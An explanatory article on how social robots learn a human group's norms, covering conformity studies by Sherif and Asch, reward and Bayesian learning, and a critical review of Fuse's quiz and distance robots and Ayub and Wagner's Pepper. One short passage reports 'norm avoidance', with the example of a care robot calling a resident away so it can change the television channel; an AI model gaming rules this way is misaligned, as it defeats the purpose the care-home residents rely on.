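# How social robots learn a human group's norms by taking part, and which norms they should follow

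## What a group norm is and how a newcomer learns one

A social robot takes part in people's activities as a helper, companion or teammate. To fit in, it has to follow the rules of conduct that the people around it already share, most of which are unwritten. Researchers in robotics, psychology and machine learning study how a robot could learn such rules from inside a group. Which of these rules it should follow is a separate and more contested question.

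*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems learn unfamiliar rules, uses the example of a new employee's first day in a care home. In the common room, the newcomer has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. A care robot that arrives the same morning has to learn the same things, but without a lifetime of experience in other common rooms. It might park in front of the armchair by the window, cut into the snack line with a tray, and switch the television to the weather at six o'clock. Nothing would break, but one resident might frown, another might go quiet, and a third might ask the staff to keep the robot out of the room.

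### What counts as a norm

A *group norm* is a rule of conduct that most members of a group follow and expect one another to follow, often without having put it into words. A *sanction* is any reaction that marks an act as unacceptable, from a raised eyebrow to exclusion. The frown, the silence and the request to remove the robot are all sanctions. According to *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, norms typically appear as common regularities in behaviour, and social sanctions and pressure hold those regularities in place.

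Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, offer a stricter version for people who design robots. On their definition a norm instructs the members of a community to do something, or to refrain from it, in a particular context. It counts as a norm only if enough members demand this of one another, to some degree, and enough of them actually comply. They write it as

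N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D marks the action as required or forbidden, f is the force of the demand, and P is the share of the community that complies. They suggest that D_f could run from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. In the care home, S is the residents and staff, C is snack time in the common room, A is going to the back of the line, and D_f might be 0.7.

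Norms depend heavily on context. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. They took the ten prescriptions named most often for each of eight places. Of those 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one place, so a robot that has learned the norms of one place has learned little about those of another.

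A behaviour is a group norm if most members do it and hold one another to it. Leaving the window armchair to the resident who always sits there is a norm, since people steer round the chair and glare at a visitor who takes it. Lining up at the coffee counter is also a norm, because people do it and insist that others do too. Malle and colleagues give taking milk in coffee as an example of a widespread preference that isn't a norm, since many people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else. A habit can belong to one person, such as a nurse who taps the door frame on her way in. Nobody copies her, and nobody would object if she stopped. A convention solves a coordination problem, where everyone gains by doing what the rest do. The card players come at three because the others do, and a player who turns up at four misses the game but isn't reproached. Conventions often become norms once people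 start to resent those who ignore them. A law comes from an authority that appoints officials to enforce it, and it can be in force without being a norm. Fire regulations may require closed corridor doors in a home where everybody props them open and would think a colleague odd for complaining.

What people do can also conflict with what they approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, call what most people do the *descriptive norm* and what most people approve or disapprove of the *injunctive norm*. They watched 139 people return to their cars in a hospital parking garage. Each driver found a handbill under the windshield wiper, and there was no bin in sight. When the experimenters had covered the floor with litter, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill; when they had cleaned it, 11% did. In half the cases, an accomplice had just dropped a handbill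 in front of the driver, which drew attention to the floor, and among those drivers the figures were 54% and 6%. Americans disapproved of littering in both conditions, and only the evidence of what other people did in the garage had changed. A robot that judged norms only by how often people did something would conclude, in the littered garage, that littering was acceptable.

### The rule and its purpose

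A newcomer can know a rule without knowing its purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), a guide for people who build robots that move among pedestrians, uses driving as an example. Neither side of the road is better in itself, but keeping to the local side helps to prevent conflicts. Suppose the care home has a keep-left rule in its corridor, and a resident with a walking frame comes towards the robot on the robot's side because that wall has the only handrail. If the robot has learned only the rule, it keeps left and blocks or hits him. If it has also learned that the rule is meant to prevent collisions, it stops or moves to the right.

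An agent can also formally follow a norm while defeating its purpose, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls norm avoidance. One way to do this is to deliberately bring about one of the norm's exceptions. For example, if nobody may change the channel while a resident is watching, a robot that needs the television for an errand could call the resident to the door and change it then.

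A rule's purpose is harder to observe than the rule itself, because the same behavior, such as keeping left in traffic, could serve several purposes. Arbitrary norms are enforced rules whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, so a newcomer has no such purpose to reason from.

### The newcomer's evidence

A newcomer can learn a group's norms from what other people do, how the group sanctions them, how it responds to the newcomer's own acts, and what people tell the newcomer. Learning by participation means using all of this evidence while acting as a member, so the newcomer's own acts produce some of the evidence.

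Watching others gives a newcomer the most data about norms but the least explanation. It shows what people do (the descriptive norm), but not whether anyone would mind if someone did otherwise. Prohibitions are especially hard to learn this way, because the evidence for them is that something doesn't happen. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, proposed a way to use that absence. Their program observes an agent, works out its goal, and generates other plans that would have reached the same goal. Steps that appear in the alternatives but never in what the agents actually do become candidate prohibitions, and steps that appear every time become candidate obligations. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change in London, although the connection exists, a rule against changing there is a reasonable guess. The observer must already know which plans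 are available and how attractive each one is in itself. Otherwise, it could mistake a road that people avoid because of potholes for a forbidden one.

Seeing somebody else sanctioned shows a newcomer that the group disapproves of something that person did. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle describes how children learn from such sanctions. They form an expectation of what is normal, notice a breach, and judge from the strength of the response whether the breach touched a strict rule or a mere convenience. But Oren and Meneguzzi point out that where nearly everyone complies, there are hardly any sanctions to learn from. Those that do occur often carry little information. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) mentions silence, avoidance, withdrawal of cooperation and exclusion, none of which identifies the broken rule.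 If the residents turn away from a visitor who sat down in the window chair with his hat on, an onlooker can't tell whether the rule concerns the chair, the hat or something else.

A robot can get evidence by acting that it could not get by watching. If nobody in a home ever touches the remote control at six, the robot must touch it to see whether anyone objects. It can also test one thing at a time. However, any trouble these trials cause falls on the residents. A lack of reaction is also hard to interpret, because people may have accepted the act, missed it, or felt silly about objecting to a machine. They may also allow a robot to do things they would never allow one another to do, or the reverse, in which case the robot learns a rule for robots rather than the group's own rule.

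Verbal instruction can cover a rule that the newcomer has never seen anyone keep or break. Malle therefore treats teaching separately from observation, for cases where the regularity is the absence of some behaviour or where the learner has never been in the relevant setting. But teaching can leave norms out. In the picture survey, participants named about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per place, and Malle and colleagues expect human teachers to pass on fewer prohibitions for that reason. An instruction's scope can also be unclear, since "Be quiet in here" may apply to this room, to this hour, or only while a certain patient sleeps. A staff handbook can contain rules that nobody has enforced for years.

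### Sherif's light and Asch's lines

People who join a group also drift towards its norms without trying to learn them. Muzafer Sherif measured this drift in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), using an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light seems to move in a completely dark room. He wanted to know what people do when they have no outside basis for comparison. He first had 19 people, each alone, estimate the movement 100 times. Each settled into a personal range around a midpoint, and the midpoints (medians) ran from 0.36 to 9.62 inches.

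He then formed eight groups of two and eight of three, whose members called out their estimates in any order they liked. In half the groups, members judged alone for one session and then together for three, and their medians converged over the joint sessions. In one pair, the gap between medians fell from 6.81 inches in the solo session to 0.34 inches in the last joint one. The other groups began together, converged at once, and then judged alone. Their members largely kept to the group's level when alone. In the four pairs that began together, the partners' solo medians differed by 0.18 to 0.73 inches. Only about a quarter of the participants thought the others had influenced them.

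Nobody in that room demanded a particular answer, so the group formed a descriptive norm but no injunctive one. Each person's estimates also helped set the level the group settled on, so a newcomer helps shape the norm while learning it. One member can have more influence than the others. In one group of three, all the members at first reported mostly no movement, which Sherif attributed to the influence of one participant, a fraternity president and football manager. Fuse (2022), in *Group Norm-Aware Robot That Obeys Implicit Rules in Human Groups*, later placed robots in small groups with a similar task, one with no clear right answer.

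In Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), groups of seven to nine young men looked at a line and said aloud which of three others matched it in length. The right answer was obvious, because the wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. All but one of the men in each group were Asch's accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 trials they unanimously gave the same wrong answer. People err less than 1% of the time when they make such comparisons without pressure. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the majority's error in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did.

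The error rate rose with the number of opponents, but only up to a point. It was 3.6% with one opponent, 13.6% with two, 31.8% with three, and 31.2% with fifteen. One truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of their usual level, but errors rose sharply again when that partner joined the majority midway.

The effect has persisted in later replications. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 subjects and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a pooled analysis of 44 close replications in which the error rate averaged 25%. Roughly two thirds of the critical answers were independent, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology's picture of human nature, though textbooks tend to portray the subjects as blindly following the group.

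For a robot that learns by watching, the interviews after Asch's sessions are as informative as the percentages. Many of those who yielded suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but gave the wrong answer anyway. Uniform public behavior can therefore hide considerable private disagreement, and the answers of ten people who can hear one another are not ten independent observations. Asch's participants gave up a correct answer when they conformed, whereas Sherif's gave up nothing by converging, because no estimate of an illusory movement was better than another.

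### Reward, probability and language models

The robots and programs that try to learn norms mostly rely on a small stock of techniques. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. For every action in every situation it keeps an estimate of the reward to expect, the action's *learned value*, and after each try it moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

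new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the value of parking by the window starts at 0, a frown counts as −1, and α is 0.5. After one frown the value is −0.5, after two it is −0.75, and the robot begins to prefer other spots. Fuller versions also count the rewards that later steps are likely to bring. In Li and colleagues' version, the newcomer's reward at each step is its reward for the task, minus a penalty λ if the community sanctions it. If λ is small, a large task reward can outweigh a few frowns. Malle and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that a plain reward function does not distinguish one person's preference from a rule of the community. A frown from a man who dislikes robots lowers the value as much as a frown on behalf of the whole room.

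In *Bayesian updating*, the learner starts with an explicit set of possible rules and gives each one a probability. After each observation, it multiplies each rule's probability by how likely that observation would be if the rule held, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that the home has a rule against changing the channel during the six o'clock news. If the rule exists, nobody changes the channel during the news on 95% of evenings; if it doesn't, nobody changes it on 50% of evenings. One evening without a change raises the probability of the rule to about 17%, and five in a row raise it to about 73%.

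That inference depends heavily on the 50% figure, the share of evenings on which the channel would stay put without a rule. If all the residents love the news, the channel stays put on 95% of evenings with or without a rule, and the robot learns nothing however long it watches. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, design their learner around this point. It assumes that the others share a set of norms but have their own desires, so it learns most from seeing someone pass up something they evidently want. One way for the learner to act on the result is to obey any rule whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

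A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model reads a description or image of the situation and chooses the next action. It need not keep a table of values or probabilities. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the model writes its current guess at the rule in ordinary sentences, with a confidence score, and revises it using the last ten steps and a record of the violations it has observed. The model has also learned a lot about human etiquette from its training text, so it may behave politely in a common room without having learned anything from the residents. Li and colleagues therefore test it on invented rules that it is unlikely to have seen before.

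## A robot that adjusts to a small group's answers and distances

Sherif's participants settled on a shared answer to a question that had no right answer, without correcting each other. Yotaro Fuse and his colleagues at Kansai University in Japan wanted a robot that could join such a group as a member. They started with a quiz about dots in *A Robot Model That Obeys a Norm of a Human Group* (Fuse, Takenouchi and Tokumaru, 2019). In later experiments, a wheeled robot had to stand at a suitable distance from people, and Fuse brought all of this work together in his thesis. The method is simple enough to follow number by number, which makes it easy to see what a robot gains and misses by copying the people around it.

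A robot can't prepare for a group like this because it doesn't know who the members will be and people won't sit through thousands of practice rounds. According to *Social Group Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a review of computational work on robots in groups, reinforcement learning needs a lot of data to capture how differently groups behave, and studies of people with robots often don't have that much. By the time Fuse's robot gives its last answer in the quiz, it has seen only eight answers from the other members.

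### The dot quiz

Three members take turns at a laptop that shows an empty white box. Each click on a button adds a black dot, up to 100. The member clicks until he or she thinks the box holds the vague amount the experimenters have chosen for that group, such as "a considerably large number of dots" (*kanari* in Japanese) or "quite a lot" (*kekko*). The others wait where they can't see the screen. Once all three have answered, they look at the three pictures together and then answer the same question again. Each group plays five rounds, without discussion.

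Opinions about these words differ widely. Thirty students who answered alone put an average of 51 dots in the box for *kanari*, with a standard deviation of 21, and 35 dots for *kekko*, with a standard deviation of 20. Nobody gains or loses anything by agreeing with the others. Fuse also notes that the early software had no button for removing a dot, so anyone who clicked too often could not correct the mistake.

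### How the robot picks a number

The 2019 program could give only four answers. Fuse and colleagues sorted the thirty students' answers into four clusters and took the centre of each cluster as a possible answer. Suppose the centres were 10, 25, 40 and 70 dots. If the two people in the group answer 22 and 44, the program treats these as 25 and 40, the nearest centres. Those two answers earn a reward r of +1, the other two earn −1, and the program updates the learned value V of each answer s:

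V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γ max V − V(s))

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a learning rate α of 0.1. The extra term, γ max V, is the value of the best available answer multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9. It is the same for all four answers, so it doesn't change which one has the highest value. In the example, the program could answer 25 or 40 but never 33, and it could not follow a group that agreed on 95 dots. In one group, it repeated the same answer, which Fuse thought unnatural.

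Fuse, Takenouchi and Tokumaru (2020), in *A Robot in a Human–Robot Group Learns Group Norms*, then put a real robot in the group. Its program, as Fuse sets it out in the thesis, can give any number from 0 to 100. A bell-shaped curve around each person's answer replaces the all-or-nothing reward, so a near miss earns almost as much as a hit. For a number n, the reward in one round is

R(n) = Σ exp(−(n − x)² / 2σ²)

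The sum runs over the other members' answers x, and σ², the variance parameter, sets the width of the curves. With σ² = 100, these are the rewards for a few numbers the robot might give:

| People's answers | Robot says 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 50 | 0.62 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| 20 and 60 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

When the two people answer 30 and 50, their curves overlap enough that the midpoint scores highest, so the robot tends to compromise. At 20 and 60 the curves hardly overlap, so the midpoint scores low, the people's own answers score highest, and the robot sides with one person. The robot switches from compromising to taking sides when the gap exceeds 2σ, which is 20 dots here. For a later experiment, Fuse lists 2σ² = 100 instead of σ² = 100, and those narrower curves would lower the threshold to about 14 dots. The experimenters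 picked people who disagreed strongly, so the robot probably took sides often. Whenever it does, the person it happens to join gets a two-to-one majority.

After each round t, the robot updates the value of every number:

V(n) ← V(n) + α [R_t(n) + γ R_{t−1}(n) + γ² R_{t−2}(n) + …]

Again α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The rule for choosing an answer looks more complicated than it is. At each number of dots, the robot compares the value of adding another dot with the value of stopping:

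Q(n, add) = V(n + 1)

Q(n, stop) = 1 / (V(n) − max V)

All the learned values are positive. The value of stopping is negative at every number except the one with the highest learned value, where the denominator is zero and Fuse sets the value to infinity. So the robot keeps clicking until it reaches that number. The two formulas could be replaced by the instruction "give the number with the highest V", where V is a smoothed tally of other people's answers.

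Before the first round, the robot has no answers to tally, so it gives each number a random starting value between 1.0 and 1.5, and its first answer is random. If the people then answer 30 and 50, the first update adds at most 0.1 × 1.21, or about 0.12, which is small compared with the 0.5 range of possible starting values. If 40 started at 1.2, it rises to 1.32 but still ranks below any number that started at 1.45.

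The first update still has an effect, because each of the 21 numbers from 30 to 50 gains at least 0.11 and some of them will have started high. The robot's second answer will therefore almost certainly be near the two people's answers, but exactly where is largely random. If the people stick to 30 and 50, the midpoint has gained 0.35 after two rounds and 0.68 after three. The robot could still choose a far-off number for its second or third answer, but not from the fourth on.

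The formula also gives older rounds more weight, whereas a discount factor normally gives them less. The robot adds the whole discounted history to its tally again after every round, so by its fifth answer it has counted the first round 3.4 times and the latest round once. If both people answered 30, 40, 50 and then 60 in the first four rounds, the robot's tally would peak at 37 when it came to give its fifth answer.

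### Five groups with a stand-in and seven with a robot

In the 2019 experiment, the third member of each group was a human collaborator in place of a robot. The collaborator pretended to answer while the laptop filled in the program's choice, so the other two thought they were playing with people. Fuse and colleagues ran five such groups. In the 2020 experiment they ran seven groups, each with two students and Sharp's RoBoHoN, a talking robot about 20 centimetres tall. RoBoHoN introduced itself and told the students it would be joining them. Four of the seven groups judged "a considerably large number", and one judged "quite a lot".

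Fuse measures agreement by the variance of a group's three answers. If the members converge, the variance falls between the first round and the fifth. To find out how much it would change anyway, the experimenters had four more people answer alone, five times for each word, and combined their answers into 16 comparison groups. The medians of Fuse's figures are as follows:

| Groups | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 5 |
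|---|---|---|
| Five with a person voicing the program's answers | 239 | 16 |
| Their 16 comparison groups | 69 | 148 |
| Seven with a real robot | 313 | 38 |
| Their 16 comparison groups | 69 | 56 |

In the median of the seven robot groups, the gap between the lowest and highest answers shrank from roughly 40 dots to roughly 14. Fuse tested whether the variance fell further in groups whose members saw each other's answers than in the comparison groups. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if seeing the answers had no effect, was 0.0019 for the five groups and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the seven.

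Those p-values are hard to trust. Four people can form four different groups of three, which makes 16 groups across four words. The statistical test treats these groups as independent, but they contain the answers of only four people, and any two groups that judged the same word share two members. Eight of the 16 also have identical figures in both experiments, so the second test reuses half of the comparison data from the first.

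The groups also differed before anyone had seen any other answers. The experimenters chose pairs who had disagreed strongly in a preliminary test, but they didn't select the four comparison people this way. A group that starts with a variance of 69 can't fall by 300, as one that starts at 313 can. Strong disagreement is also partly chance, since a person who gives an unusually high answer once will tend to give a more ordinary one later. Some of that correction would have happened between the preliminary test and the first round, but perhaps not all. In the second set of comparison groups, six started with a variance above 100. The variance fell in all six, by between 16% and 71%, although nobody in them saw anyone else's answers.

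A bigger problem is that the variance includes the robot's own answer. If two people answer 30 and 50 in every round, regardless of what the others say, and the robot starts at random with 90, the variance is 622. If the robot moves to 40 by the fifth round, the variance falls to 67. By Fuse's measure this group has converged strongly, yet neither person has changed their answer. A random first answer between 0 and 100 adds at least 190 to a group's variance on average, and the seven robot groups started at between 183 and 644. A good part of the fall in variance may therefore show only that the robot adjusted its answers as programmed.

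There are still signs that people changed their answers. In six of the seven robot groups the variance fell by about 88% or more, a much larger drop than in any comparison group that started far apart. Fuse noticed that in four groups some people's answers moved towards the robot's previous one. In the group that judged "quite a lot", one student hardly changed their answer. The variance there was still 172 at the end, so two of the members were at least 28 dots apart. A fairer test would leave out the robot's answers and compare the two people with pairs who had disagreed just as much but answered alone. Even that test would not show whether the people were following the robot or each other. To separate these two influences, Fuse later put one person in a group with two robots.

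### Keeping the right distance

How far apart people stand is a more practical matter for a robot in a common room than the numbers in the quiz, which have little to do with what it would face there. This distance changes with the situation. Fuse gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers tolerate strangers at a distance they would normally find unpleasant. When the train empties, they spread out again without discussing it.

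The distance program works much like the quiz program, with distances in place of numbers of dots. At every step the robot measures the distance between each pair of the other members, which gives three distances for three people. It computes a reward R(d) for every possible distance d by adding up bell-shaped curves around the measured ones, and then updates the learned values:

V(d) ← (1 − α) V(d) + α (R(d) + γ max V)

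The term γ max V is again the same for every distance, so it doesn't affect which distance has the highest value. The robot takes that distance as the one the group is keeping. It then moves to the spot within half a metre that minimises the sum of the squared differences between that distance and its own distances to the other members. If three people stand at three corners of a square, the robot ends up near the fourth corner, a little inside the square.

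With a real robot, Fuse used a learning rate of 0.6 and a step of half a second. Each update leaves 40% of the old differences in value, so 16% remain after one second and less than 3% after two. By then, how people were standing before has almost no effect on the robot. In an earlier virtual experiment, the learning rate was 0.1 but the steps were only about a tenth of a second, so 12% remained after two seconds. The quiz program, by contrast, gives too much weight to the opening round.

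A short memory suits the task Fuse set, because the robot has to keep up with people who are moving. As the train empties, the robot would back away, but only because the other passengers already had. A person who knows the norm can step back first, or board a nearly empty train and choose a seat away from the one other passenger. The program has no record of which distances go with which situations, so it would have to work out the right distance for a crowded train again each time it boarded one.

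Fuse and Tokumaru (2020), in *Navigation Model for a Robot as a Human Group Member*, first tried the distance program in a virtual park. Three robots gathered around a stationary fourth, spread out to play catch with it, and gathered again. Two people each steered one of the moving robots by keyboard, and a computer steered the third. In some groups, the computer ran the distance program and followed a robot steered by a person. In others, it ran a simple comparison program that drove its robot at constant speed from a start to a goal, and the two people followed it. Ten viewers watched recordings and rated each robot on a scale from leader to follower. They then learned that a computer was steering one robot and guessed which.

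The viewers rated the distance program as a follower, much like the followers that people steered. They also identified it as the computer more often than they identified the comparison program. Fuse thinks this is because they expected a computer to follow. On this reading, the viewers who wrongly picked a human-steered follower in the comparison groups were mistaking a person for the program, which would mean that the program moves as a person does. But the distance program always followed and the comparison program always led, so the results don't show whether the viewers were responding to the program or to its role. The follower rating is also a minor finding, since the program was built to follow, and the viewers' greater success at picking it out is poor evidence that it passed for human.

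The experiment with a real robot was better controlled. Fuse, Ayedoun and Tokumaru (2022), in *Group Norm-Aware Robot Adaptively Maintains Suitable Interpersonal Distance in Human-Robot Group*, used a cart 1.3 metres tall with a cylindrical body and a painted face. The organiser stood still in a room of 6.4 by 3.7 metres. A second experimenter, who played the leader, walked towards him with a participant and the robot, stopping for a while on the way. Twelve engineering students each did this four times, twice with the distance program and twice with a comparison program, in an order that varied between students. After each trial they rated the robot from 0 ("disagree a lot") to 5 ("agree a lot").

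On average, the students gave the distance program 3.46 for "adaptable" and the comparison program 1.63. The scores were 1.42 and 3.71 for "selfish", and 3.83 and 1.71 for "responsive". They differed least for "mechanical", at 3.25 and 3.83, so the students found even the robot they preferred fairly mechanical. Fuse attributes this partly to the robot's plain design and the simple task. The robot also lagged slightly before reacting to the leader, while it calculated where to stand.

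The comparison robot was a weak baseline. It drove along a fixed path, which the experimenters had taken from the starting and finishing positions of an earlier group of people, and it kept moving when the leader stopped. Fuse defends this choice by saying that existing navigation methods need to know the goal in advance, and here the goal depended on where everyone else ended up. That explains why there was no existing method to compare against, but the students were still comparing a robot that reacted to people with one that didn't. A robot that stopped whenever the leader stopped, with no preferred distance programmed in, might have done just as well. The distance program also kept the robot turned towards the middle of the group, while the comparison program turned it in the direction of travel, so some of the ratings may reflect which way the painted face pointed.

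Fuse's statistical test also treats the 24 ratings of each robot as independent, although they come from 12 people who each rated it twice. This probably doesn't matter much, because the differences are so large. A more important limitation is that the ratings measure impressions. Trackers recorded where everybody stood every half second, but to show that the robot kept the right distance, Fuse offers only four typical paths, two for each program. Fuse doesn't report how far the robot was from where a person would have stood. Fuse and colleagues say that the approach may appear overly simplistic.

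### Whether matching people is learning a norm

The argument that these robots learn norms rests on Sherif, whose groups formed a norm by convergence alone. If convergence is enough for people, it is hard to see why a robot that converges with them should have to do more to learn a norm. Copying also works well wherever most people follow the rules. In the care home, for example, a robot that joins the back of the snack line because everyone else does causes no problems.

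But that norm was only descriptive. In Li and colleagues' view, responses to violations sustain a social norm, and Fuse's programs have no input for such responses. Each program calculates its reward from other people's answers or positions, so a student who laughed at the robot's answer of 90 dots would not have changed any of its values.

The programs also cannot recognise when someone violates a norm. Suppose a resident of the care home regularly stands much too close to the others, who lean away and complain to the nurses. The distance program treats each of his positions as an ordinary measurement, so the more often he does this, the closer the robot will stand to people. A person in the room would see the others lean away and take that as evidence for a larger distance.

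Taking part in the quiz adds little to what the robot learns. The formula for the 2020 program doesn't include the robot's own answers, so the robot would learn the same thing by watching, as long as the other members gave the same answers. Taking part can affect what it learns only through the other members, who see its answers and may adjust to them. The robot can't try out an answer to see whether anybody objects.

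The robot also can't apply what it learns to anything else. The quiz robot could keep to its group's level when judging alone, as Sherif's participants did, but only for the word the group had judged, where its values would still peak at the group's number. A person who has learned that this group uses "considerably" for small amounts would probably expect it to use "quite a lot" for even smaller ones, but the robot starts each new word with a new table of random values.

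Fuse's thesis distinguishes action-level norms from belief-level norms, which is roughly the difference between a rule and its purpose. The programs deal only with the action level, and Fuse acknowledges that the robots "just pretended to understand" what the norm meant. Fuse hopes that later robots will infer people's beliefs from their actions. A robot that knew a rule's purpose would not know from that alone whether anyone minds when the rule is broken.

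The agents that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built learn existing norms as explicit rules and then comply with them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that people also decide when following a norm makes sense. They suggest that an agent should follow its learned rules in familiar situations and adjust them in new ones, based on what the rules are for. Fuse's robots can't do this because they have only a favourite number or distance, not a rule.

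Pham (2026), in *A Robot Among People*, doubts that a robot should aim to fit in, and argues that it should bring a group's unspoken assumptions into the open and help the members renegotiate their norms. A robot that silently adopts the group's average gives nobody a reason to discuss the norm. People may want that from a robot that serves snacks, but they may want it less in a team whose unspoken rules work against some of its members.

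Fuse's programs handle one quantity at a time, while a working robot has to combine its norms with everything else it is doing. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, propose an adaptive control architecture for robots that take social norms into account. Fuse has moved partly into simulation, publishing a 2024 study of norm-aware mobile robots in a virtual space and a February 2026 study in which simulated people and robots conform to one another's opinions.

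Two of the newer experiments with people address what the quiz left out. In *Enryo as Considerate Action-Refraining*, Kawai, Fuse and colleagues (2026) study how people see agents that hold back from acting, which is called *enryo* in Japanese when it is done out of consideration. A program that learns only from what others visibly do has trouble with this. If a resident leaves the last biscuit for somebody else, the program has no answer or distance to record.

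The other change was to give the members something to lose. *Unleashing Fairness* (Fuse, Ashida and colleagues, 2023) puts a norm-aware agent into the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People can therefore reject an offer they think unfair by giving up their own share, and the proposer learns from a refusal that the offer was unacceptable as well as unusual. In the dot quiz, a student who found the robot's answer absurd could only look at the picture and start clicking again.

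## Robots that ask or are taught what is allowed in each place

Fuse's robots could not find out whether anyone minded what they did. A robot that can talk could ask. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried this at Pennsylvania State University with Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. Someone drove Pepper to a series of rooms. In each one, it had to work out what kind of room it was and then ask a person what it was allowed to do there.

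Pepper stores its norms by type of room, which makes sense given that most prescriptions in the picture survey by Malle and colleagues were specific to one place.

### How Pepper learns a room

Pepper films for 20 seconds while turning its head from side to side. A neural network, already trained on photographs of places, converts each image into a long list of numbers, and images of similar places give similar lists. Pepper groups similar lists and stores the average of each group, the *centroid*. One kind of room can have several centroids and often needs them, since two bathrooms on the same campus looked drastically different through Pepper's camera.

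In the next room, Pepper measures how far the new lists are from every stored centroid. If the nearest centroid is farther than a fixed threshold, Pepper says that it doesn't know this kind of room. Otherwise, a small classifier picks the most likely kind, and Pepper names it aloud. In either case, the experimenter types the correct label. Each new image then shifts the nearest centroid for that kind of room slightly, or starts a new one if none is close enough.

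A network that trains only on new rooms tends to forget the old ones, and Pepper can't reuse its old images because it deletes them after each visit. It keeps the centroids and a measure of how widely the images were spread around them. It uses these to generate artificial examples of the old rooms, then retrains the classifier on those examples and the new images together. The whole procedure takes about 58 seconds, and Pepper has to be in the room for 47 of them.

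Ayub and Wagner took Pepper to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. The robot recognised that a kind of room was new in four of five cases, and it named a familiar kind correctly in four of five. One more mistake would have lowered either figure from 80% to 60%, so the test is too small to give a reliable measure of accuracy. Current vision models can usually name an everyday room from a single photograph, but finding out what people allow there is still hard.

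Pepper could ask about six actions: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, walking and watching (taking pictures). In each place it picked up to three at random and asked whether they were permitted, and the experimenter typed yes or no. Ayub and Wagner set the limit at three because they expected more questions to annoy people. Choosing at random wastes some of these few questions. For example, Pepper asked about talking quietly in both libraries but never asked about walking in either.

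The robot learned, for example, not to take pictures in a bathroom, but it had to film the room for 20 seconds to recognize it as a bathroom.

All the questions were about permission, so Pepper could learn that it may be quiet in a library, but not that it must be. It also never acted on what it had learned, which Ayub and Wagner left for future work. People therefore had no robot behavior to react to, and Pepper learned only what a person told it, without taking part.

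### One yes and one no

Pepper stores each norm as an interval, an idea from Dempster-Shafer theory, which is a way of reasoning with evidence that distinguishes ignorance from disagreement. A robot that used a single probability could give 0.5 to "people may eat in this library" either because it had asked nobody or because it had asked a hundred people and half said yes.

In Dempster-Shafer theory, the robot divides one unit of support among "allowed", "not allowed" and "could be either". The interval runs from the support for "allowed" to everything that doesn't count against it:

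lower end (belief) = support for "allowed"

upper end (plausibility) = 1 − support for "not allowed"

Before anyone answers, all the support is on "could be either" and the interval is [0, 1]. Suppose the robot gives each person's answer a weight of 0.8. Anna says that eating isn't allowed. This puts 0.8 on "not allowed", leaves 0.2 on "could be either", and gives the interval [0, 0.2]. Ben says that it is allowed, which on its own would give [0.8, 1]. Dempster's rule combines the two answers by multiplying their shares:

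| | Ben: allowed (0.8) | Ben: could be either (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: not allowed (0.8) | contradiction, 0.64 | not allowed, 0.16 |
| Anna: could be either (0.2) | allowed, 0.16 | could be either, 0.04 |

The rule discards the contradiction and scales the remaining 0.36 up to one. "Allowed" and "not allowed" each end up with about 0.44 and "could be either" with 0.11, so the interval is [0.44, 0.56]. Its middle is still 0.5, as it was before anyone answered, but it is much narrower. With five people on each side, it would shrink almost to a point. The robot has reason to ask more people when the interval is wide, and to find out why they disagree when it is narrow and around 0.5. The rule assumes that the answers are independent, so it would give Ben's too much weight if he had only repeated someone else's, as many of Asch's subjects did.

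Pepper's program uses the intervals differently. It stores [1, 1] after a single yes and [0, 0] after a single no, both of which mean complete certainty. Dempster's rule can't combine a certain yes with a certain no, because they conflict completely and leave nothing to rescale. Pepper instead moves one end of the interval halfway. The experimenter said that talking quietly wasn't permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second, and the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. Taken literally, that means there is some evidence against talking quietly and none for it, although one of the two answers was yes. Pepper also got one yes and one no for being quiet in a library, but it ended up with [0.5, 1]. Only the order of the answers can explain the difference, and order doesn't matter under Dempster's rule.

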